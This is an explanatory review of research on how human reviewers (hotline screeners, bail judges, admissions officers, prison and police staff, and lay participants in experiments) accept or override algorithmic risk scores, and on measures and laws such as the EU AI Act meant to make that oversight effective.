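Screeners evidently noticed many of the families whose risk the tool had understated. They were worse at spotting overstated risk. Outside the highest scores, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones. They also investigated more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a "wrong" score here is only one that the tool miscalculated, and even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to a particular child's safety.

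The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the corrections were useful. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11–15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other families.

The fault didn't affect families at random, though. A query that wrongly returns zero distorts scores most for families with a long history in the records, and that history would worry a screener with or without a score. So the comparison shows that screeners used other information, but not how much a wrong score changed their decisions.

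Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, screeners investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, which suggests that wrong scores did not influence their decisions. But the share of such calls they investigated rose from 58% before the county introduced the tool to 71% afterwards, which is hard to explain if the displayed score made no difference. Perhaps the families with understated scores were unusually worrying in other ways, or perhaps working with the tool taught screeners which records to check.

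De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. Their paper also describes earlier research in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommended sentences too low or too high. Judges tended to follow recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly low and to discount those that were mistakenly high. The hotline staff did better with scores that were too low, so which errors reviewers catch may depend on the job.

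### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

The hotline study couldn't follow up on families that screeners chose not to investigate. Research on bail has a similar gap, because jailed defendants have no chance to commit a new crime or miss a court date.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where an algorithm recommended releasing about 84% of defendants before trial and detaining the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

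Strict judges may see less misconduct than lenient ones simply because they release fewer people. To measure skill instead of strictness, the study compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate among people the algorithm would have released

A judge's overrides can be tested by comparing the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released with the rate among an equally large group chosen by the algorithm. If the judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm's group is the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's group has the higher misconduct rate, the overrides made decisions less accurate. Court records show the rate for the judge's group but not for the algorithm's, because judges jailed some of the people whom the algorithm would have released.

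To estimate the second rate, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning judges to cases roughly at random within each shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others. For example, if one judge releases 80% of low-score defendants and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 13% commit misconduct, a straight line through these two points gives 14% for a judge who releases everybody. That is the estimate for all low-score defendants, including those in jail. The researchers fitted such a line across all the judges and repeated this for different score cut-offs. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines didn't have to extend far.

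By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all cases, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The result doesn't depend much on how the lines are extrapolated. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

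Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than somebody who picked the same number of defendants to release at random. This claim is much less certain, because the standard error of 14 points implies a range from about 41% to 97%. It also relies more heavily on the estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. Together, these figures imply that the people in jail were less risky than the people outside:

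- Of 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, and 132 of those committed misconduct.
- If judges had released all 1,000, about 147 would have done so.
- The 170 in jail would therefore have added only 15 cases, a rate of about 9%.

The true rate for all defendants could be as high as 16.7%, which is within the margin of error. If it were, the 170 would have added 35 cases, a rate of about 21%, and the judges would have been jailing riskier people, though still less accurately than the algorithm.

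### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges improved on the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify which ones, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into a "high-skill" and a "low-skill" group. A judge counted as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so even a judge with an 80% chance of being worse would qualify. Even so, misconduct rates in the high-skill group were 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's on average, while those in the low-skill group were 3.5 percentage points higher. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases also predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance.

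The high-skill judges rejected recommendations about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with only 62 judges and several characteristics to compare, that finding needs confirmation.

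Angelova and colleagues think the groups differed mainly in how they used private information, meaning facts the judge has but the algorithm doesn't use. In this court, such facts came mostly from a written report, because judges usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The report included details such as whether the defendant was homeless and whether a court officer considered them a threat to others. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict it. In a survey, low-skill judges also gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

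Low-skill judges may also have reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates barely changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about p = 0.06 if the two estimates are independent.

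### When a reviewer knows something the algorithm doesn't

An algorithm gives the same score to everyone whose recorded facts are the same, so a reviewer who knows one more relevant fact can improve on it. Suppose 100 calls to a hotline receive the same score, and 20 of the families need help. The caller mentions a child left alone overnight in 15 of those 20 cases, and in only 5 of the other 80. A screener who investigates the 20 calls that mention it will find 15 families in need. Another screener might instead choose 20 calls because the caller sounded upset, which the algorithm also didn't record. If callers sound upset equally often whether or not the family needs help, this screener will find only about four families in need, no more than by choosing at random.

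Such overrides can help even when the algorithm is more accurate on average. In a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, researchers estimated that advisers had plausibly used context the algorithm didn't have to target about two thirds of their interventions.

Reviewers may also have a goal that the score leaves out. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes the offence less blameworthy. Such an override could make predictions less accurate without being a mistake. The bail study largely avoids this problem, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

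### A random score in college admissions

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, randomised the scores that admissions officers saw in an experiment covering 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission and turned it into a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same method and were about equally accurate, but the researchers had trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two.

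The models disagreed about 73% of the applicants, by about two points on average. For each application, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, so the same applicant might appear as a 6 or an 8. This let the researchers vary the scores of real applicants without knowingly giving anyone a worse one.

When the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants shown with the higher score and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). It also didn't grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, though one would expect it to if officers were following the score.

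Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions were "largely invariant" to the choice of score. The data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, which could matter to the people who received the lower score.

The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The experiment can't show which. Applicants with higher scores were admitted far more often, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models were trained to predict admission from much of the same material that officers read, so the scores would have matched the decisions fairly well even if nobody had looked at them.

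The university also gave officers little reason to defer to the score. It presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and officers also read essays and reference letters. The experiment shows that officers could resist an arbitrary difference in scores, but it can't establish whether their own decisions were good, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit.

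### Prisons and police forces that rarely override

Overrides are far rarer at some institutions. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, among other risks. Staff enter facts about the prisoner, the tool proposes a low, medium or high risk level, and about 100 "validators" decide whether to accept it. An official told AlgorithmWatch that validators agreed with the tool's level in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

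The tool makes many mistakes that validators could in principle correct. *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) reports that a 2024 audit found the tool's full assessment missed 72% of prisoners who went on to reoffend violently. But the agreement rate doesn't show how many of those prisoners the validators moved to a higher level, or whether the validators could have recognised them.

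Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built models that predicted reoffending more accurately from the same 43 facts that staff enter. So some of the information needed for better ratings was already on file. But a validator may not have been able to use it, since the researchers needed the records of more than 17,000 releases to work out how much weight to give each fact.

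Agreement is similarly high with VioGén, the Spanish police tool. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. It had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Most women receive a low rating, however, and The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) puts the share at about 85% of active cases. If that share was similar when the killings happened, women with higher ratings were more than four times as likely to be killed as women with low ones, even though they received more protection. The ratings therefore contained useful information, and an officer who often overrode them could have done harm. The figures don't show how many of the 55 women had told the police something that should have led an officer to raise the rating.

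Agreement with official risk tools isn't always high. In Canadian prisons, the final security level matches the rating scale in only 75% of cases, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca (2023).

Reviewers can keep following a tool even after its recommendations change sharply. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a tool for immigration officers that stopped recommending release in June 2017. The tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. Their supervisors offset part of this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. On the child welfare hotline, by contrast, screeners dropped about a third of the calls labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to drop each one.

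### Why the records don't reveal the motive

Records of real decisions contain the score and the decision, but not what the reviewer thought of the algorithm. A hotline screener who investigates a family with a mistaken mandatory label might trust the tool or fear blame, and the county's records would be the same either way.

Martínez Cristóbal argues that Spanish officials defer to the system because they are overworked and because anyone who contradicts it has to justify doing so and takes the blame if things go wrong. This is a plausible account of their incentives, but it rests on legal texts, audits and earlier research. Martínez Cristóbal did not measure what officials believe or fear.

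Sudden changes in a recommendation can help rule out some explanations for judges' decisions. In the bail study, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the algorithm's advice switched from release to detention. Defendants just above and below that line pose similar risks, so a gradual rise in danger can't explain the drop. But the score judges saw also changed there, from 5 to 6 on a six-point scale. Some judges may have thought defendants who scored 6 were much more dangerous than those who scored 5, while others may have worried about releasing someone against official advice.

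Elections offer a better test of the second motive because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Their opinion of the algorithm's ability probably did not change so much over that short period. The extra compliance made little difference to misconduct rates, so public scrutiny did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

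### Are people and AI better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments that compared people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. They report that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake. Results were more favourable in tasks where people created something, such as text.

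People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. The bail judges fit this second pattern, as do the radiologists who gained no accuracy on average from an AI that was better than most of them. The difference may arise because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong, but the review compared different experiments, so it can't establish that this is the reason.

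The experiments in the review date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. If the pattern still holds, there are now more tasks in which a reviewer's overrides would lower accuracy on average. But matching the better of the person or the algorithm alone is a demanding standard, and an institution may not know in advance which is better. People with AI did do better on average than people working alone, so a hospital or court that adds an algorithm can make better decisions than it did before, but worse ones than the algorithm would make alone.

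## What helps reviewers correct the wrong scores and keep the right ones?

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes helped them catch its errors in two experiments but did little in a third. The evidence for most other methods is similarly mixed or weaker. A useful method has to help people correct more wrong scores without leading them to change too many right ones, but some tests count only the wrong scores that people corrected.

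### How a warning can lower accuracy

Suppose a system scores 100 cases and gets 90 right. A manager then warns the reviewers not to trust it too much.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores corrected (out of 10) | 4 | 6 |
| Right scores changed (out of 90) | 2 | 7 |
| Total overrides | 6 | 13 |
| Right decisions at the end | 92 | 89 |

The warning more than doubles the number of overrides. Reviewers correct two more wrong scores but also change five more right ones, so accuracy falls from 92% to 89%. A manager who looked only at overrides and corrections might think the warning worked. There are nine right scores for every wrong one, so for accuracy to improve, the share of wrong scores corrected has to rise by more than nine times as many percentage points as the share of right scores changed. Here the share corrected rises by 20 points, and changing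 two more right scores than before is enough to cancel that gain.

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a wrong score does three times as much harm as changing a right one, the warning slightly reduces the total harm, from 20 units (6 × 3 + 2) to 19 (4 × 3 + 7). A child welfare office might accept more changes to right scores in order to miss fewer wrong ones.

Measures can change how able reviewers think the system is, who they expect to be held responsible for the decision, or how much effort they put into checking. Lowering reviewers' overall opinion of a system makes them more likely to override all its scores, right or wrong. Extra checking can help them correct the wrong scores and keep the right ones, but only if they can tell which are which.

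### Judging before seeing the score

Asking reviewers for their own answer first mainly affects how much effort they make, because they can't start from the system's score. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 lay people from Spain to read witness statements about three defendants and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the third case, an AI's assessment contradicted the statements. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other saw the assessment first.

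Of those who judged first, 66% gave the right answer in the third case, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's mistake. But the first group then saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or change it. At that step, only 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.256).

Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the AI's wrong answer and 58 gave the right one, so the other 67 chose "medium". Many seem to have compromised between the AI and the witnesses, even if they had just reached the right answer alone.

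A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. The AI was wrong in three cases, and about 30% of each group got all three right when they could see its assessment. Agudo and colleagues compared these assisted decisions only for the cases in which the AI was wrong, so the comparisons don't show whether judging first makes people reject more correct advice.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. In one cited by Agudo and colleagues, people estimated defendants' risk most accurately when they judged it both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment. In another, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing a suggestion followed fewer wrong ones. Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by having the person decide, the AI give a second opinion, and someone else settle disagreements. They didn't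 test this arrangement, which would need more staff.

### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which participants, imagining they were clinicians, classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. A fictitious AI suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong about ten of them, all with the same 60:40 mix of colours. It was right about the pictures with the reverse proportions.

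| Experiment | What participants read | Errors on pictures the AI got wrong | Errors on mirror-image pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | Worked without the AI | 4% | 13% |

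In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read the "20% wrong" message made about 2.1 mistakes on average over all 60 pictures, compared with 3.4 for those who read nothing about accuracy. These totals include both wrong AI answers that students accepted and right ones that they changed. But the two groups differed significantly only in the second half of the pictures that the AI got wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy, although the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups didn't differ significantly even on those pictures (p = 0.997).

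The second experiment gave some of its 198 participants a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read it followed the wrong advice less often (p = 0.005) and were no more likely to reject the right advice on the mirror-image pictures.

The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people, and this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Participants who worked without the AI made about two mistakes in 60 pictures, while those who worked with it made about four, whether or not they were warned. The AI's bad advice therefore caused more mistakes than its good advice prevented.

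Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. On the type of picture the AI had got wrong, the error rate was 24% for people who had read no warning, 15% for those who had read one and 6% for those who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning stopped people from copying the AI's mistakes later, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never used it. However, testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they didn't differ significantly.

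The warning may have worked mainly by making people look more carefully, rather than by lowering their opinion of the AI's ability. In the first experiment, students who read nothing about accuracy gave the most accurate estimate of the AI's error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%) but still followed more wrong advice than any other group. In the second, warned participants were more likely than unwarned ones to notice any errors (93% against 82%). Among those who noticed errors, warned participants estimated only a slightly higher error rate, and the difference wasn't significant.

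People could find the right answer in this task by looking carefully, because it was visible in the picture. A radiologist with a blurred X-ray may not find the error however hard they look. A warning could then lead them to reject scores more or less at random, as in the example with 100 cases.

### When a correction takes work

Overriding a score often takes longer than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra effort on 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Some participants could reject a figure by marking it incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

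Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. They were slightly more accurate in the raw results, at 68% against 66%, but the regression showed no difference. The paper's abstract mentions that they accepted more wrong suggestions but not that they also accepted more right ones, so it makes the requirement sound worse than it was.

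The balance also depends on how often the system is wrong. Beck and colleagues measured performance on seven tables, and the AI's figure was wrong in four of them. If a system were right 90% of the time, the drop in mistaken rejections would affect a much larger share of cases, and requiring a correction might raise accuracy overall. The requirement would still lead reviewers to accept more of the system's errors, which could be unacceptable if those errors were serious.

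The same caution applies to the finding about people who were sceptical of AI. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, the sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more right figures. Scepticism improves accuracy when more than half of the suggestions are wrong, but with a better system the sceptics might have been the least accurate.

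Beck and colleagues recommend that one group flag errors and another correct them, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it. A school could ask one teacher to flag doubtful marks and another to mark those exercises again. The experiment didn't test this division of labour.

### Errors that reviewers can't see

Effort is wasted if the reviewer cannot recognise a wrong score. In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. They saw nine facts about each pupil, such as the family's socio-economic status and the pupil's favourite subject, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose almost identical recommendations from the two sources. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged,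 and others could adjust it.

Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, and their predictions were slightly worse as a result. They missed the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who couldn't adjust them. They were also less likely to adjust recommendations that were badly wrong, changing 60% of those that were at least 26 percentiles out and 64% of the others (p = 0.02). When they did adjust the badly wrong recommendations, they made smaller changes than they made to the others.

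Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake", but these monitors had no way to tell when the model was badly wrong. They had the same facts as the model and received no feedback, and the largest errors concerned pupils who had done much better or worse than those facts suggested. A teacher with an answer key does have a way to detect errors, as did the child welfare screeners who could look up a family's records.

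The result is a good argument against adding a reviewer who has no information that the system lacks, but it also shows why an institution might add one anyway. Participants were more confident in their predictions when they could adjust them, and more of them chose the algorithm over the other person. They adjusted recommendations from both sources about equally often, but changed the other person's by about 0.9 percentiles more.

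### Showing where the system goes wrong

A single accuracy figure does little to help reviewers choose which scores to check. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong about every picture with one particular mix of colours and right about all the others, but "20% wrong" didn't show which pictures to check. Accuracy figures for each type of case would still affect perceived ability, but they would lower it only for the types the AI often gets wrong.

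Suppose the 100 scores, of which the system gets 90 right, are for 80 short answers and 20 essays. The system scores 76 of the short answers correctly (95%) and 14 of the essays (70%). A reviewer who knows only the overall figure has no reason to treat essays differently from short answers, but one who knows both rates can find six of the ten errors by checking just the essays, a fifth of the work.

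Vicente and Matute didn't test figures of this kind, which might not be enough on their own. The Danish family doctors received equal accuracy figures for an AI and a dipstick but gave the AI much less weight. Reviewers would probably also need instructions on what to do with each type of case.

Knowing which errors reviewers tend to miss would also help. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. A bonus or a warning can't supply that knowledge, but a specialist might catch more of them.

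Explanations can also show reviewers how reliable a particular score is. In principle, an explanation lets a reviewer find the faulty step. But it may just make the system seem more able, and then reviewers will accept more of its wrong scores too. According to Vicente and Matute, some studies have found that explanations reduce over-reliance and others that they increase it. They also note that Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together.

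Practice on known errors could improve both reviewers' opinion of the system and their skill at checking it. Encountering errors alone doesn't seem to be enough. Beck and colleagues gave some participants three wrong suggestions at the start of the task and others three right ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven. But the researchers don't describe giving any feedback on the first three, so many participants may not have realised that the AI was wrong. In He and colleagues' experiment, a tutorial that explained people's mistakes had no significant effect on accuracy overall. A better test would give reviewers a mix of right and wrong scores with immediate feedback, then measure how they handle both in new cases.

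### Should a tool signal competence and accountability?

In their study of Greek teachers, Goulas and colleagues recommend that marking tools signal competence and accountability. They think teachers keep an AI's harsh marks because it seems able and responsible. If so, a tool that seems more able and responsible will lead teachers to keep more of its marks, including the wrong ones.

The advice works better if the signal varies with the quality of each mark. A tool could show high confidence in a mark for a multiple-choice answer and flag an unusual essay for the teacher to check. Signals of accountability are harder to use this way. If a company promises to take responsibility for its marks, students have someone to complain to, but a teacher can't tell from the promise which marks are wrong and may feel less need to check them.

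The published ratings suggest that teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague. If so, the study provides little basis for predicting the effect of a more impressive tool.

The follow-up trial should provide some evidence on whether explanations help. Goulas and colleagues hoped to recruit 1,500 teachers, each of whom would mark several short pieces of work in about nine minutes. Some of the AI's marks are accurate and others aren't, so the researchers can count both the wrong marks teachers correct and the right marks they change. However, the teachers who get a rationale also get extra context about the task and the marking criteria, so it will be hard to tell which helped. The trial was due to end in January 2026, but its registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

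### Making reviewers answer for how they decide

Requiring reviewers to explain what they checked makes them accountable for their own review, which affects how much effort they put in. Earlier experiments on accountability had mixed results. In the most promising recent experiment, doctors saw a reminder of their responsibility when they disagreed with an AI, but there were only 24 doctors in each group.

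Rewarding good results isn't an obvious substitute. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was small and most people couldn't win it, so a larger one might have worked, but it couldn't have taught anyone the reporting rules.

How an institution asks for reasons probably matters too. Many institutions ask for a written reason only when someone overrides the score, so keeping it is quicker. Beck and colleagues raise the question of whether loan officers reject fewer AI recommendations when a rejection requires extra paperwork. An institution could avoid this imbalance by asking for a short note on the evidence in a random sample of all decisions, including those that kept the score.

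### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't always prevent it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had just read that AI can be wrong followed its wrong advice about as often as people who hadn't.

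The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers much of the work in which professionals review scores, including some policing, welfare and education. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 14, on human oversight, may apply when AI helps to grade or assess students. But the oversight duty isn't in force yet for these uses. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed it by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and left the requirements themselves unchanged. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

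Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes only delayed the problem, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objects instead that rules on human oversight assume an ability people often lack. Agudo and colleagues cite his argument in a 2022 article that judging the accuracy of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself. If Green is right, a legal duty of oversight can create a false sense of security and leave overseers to take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

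### Can oversight be designed to work?

One reply to Green is that people can oversee a system under the right conditions, and that institutions can check whether those conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues list four such conditions, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) draw on in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which tiredness can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly.

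Some arrangements clearly don't help reviewers correct the wrong scores and keep the right ones. Sele and Chugunova's participants could change every recommendation but didn't know enough to spot the bad ones. Spanish police officers who could raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it could correct only the scores that were too low.

Time also matters. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark badly.

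A better interface can solve some of these problems. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their comments had any effect. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the job more interesting, and they liked being able to share examples with each other. They still doubted that their work mattered, with some reason, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study measured how the tutors experienced the job, so it doesn't show whether the changes helped them catch more errors.

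Overrides may also help in some places and not in others. Lee and colleagues cite research on the Allegheny County hotline in which screeners reduced the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation to 9%, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced. In Kentucky, however, judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a comparable white defendant. Giving someone the power to override isn't enough to ensure the first result and prevent the second.

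This makes local testing important. A school could mix old exercises with agreed marks into a teacher's usual work and attach a wrong AI mark to some of those exercises. It could then count how many wrong marks the teacher corrects and how many right ones the teacher changes. No student would receive a false mark. If the final marks were no more accurate than the AI's own, Green's objection would hold for that school, regardless of its procedures for human oversight.
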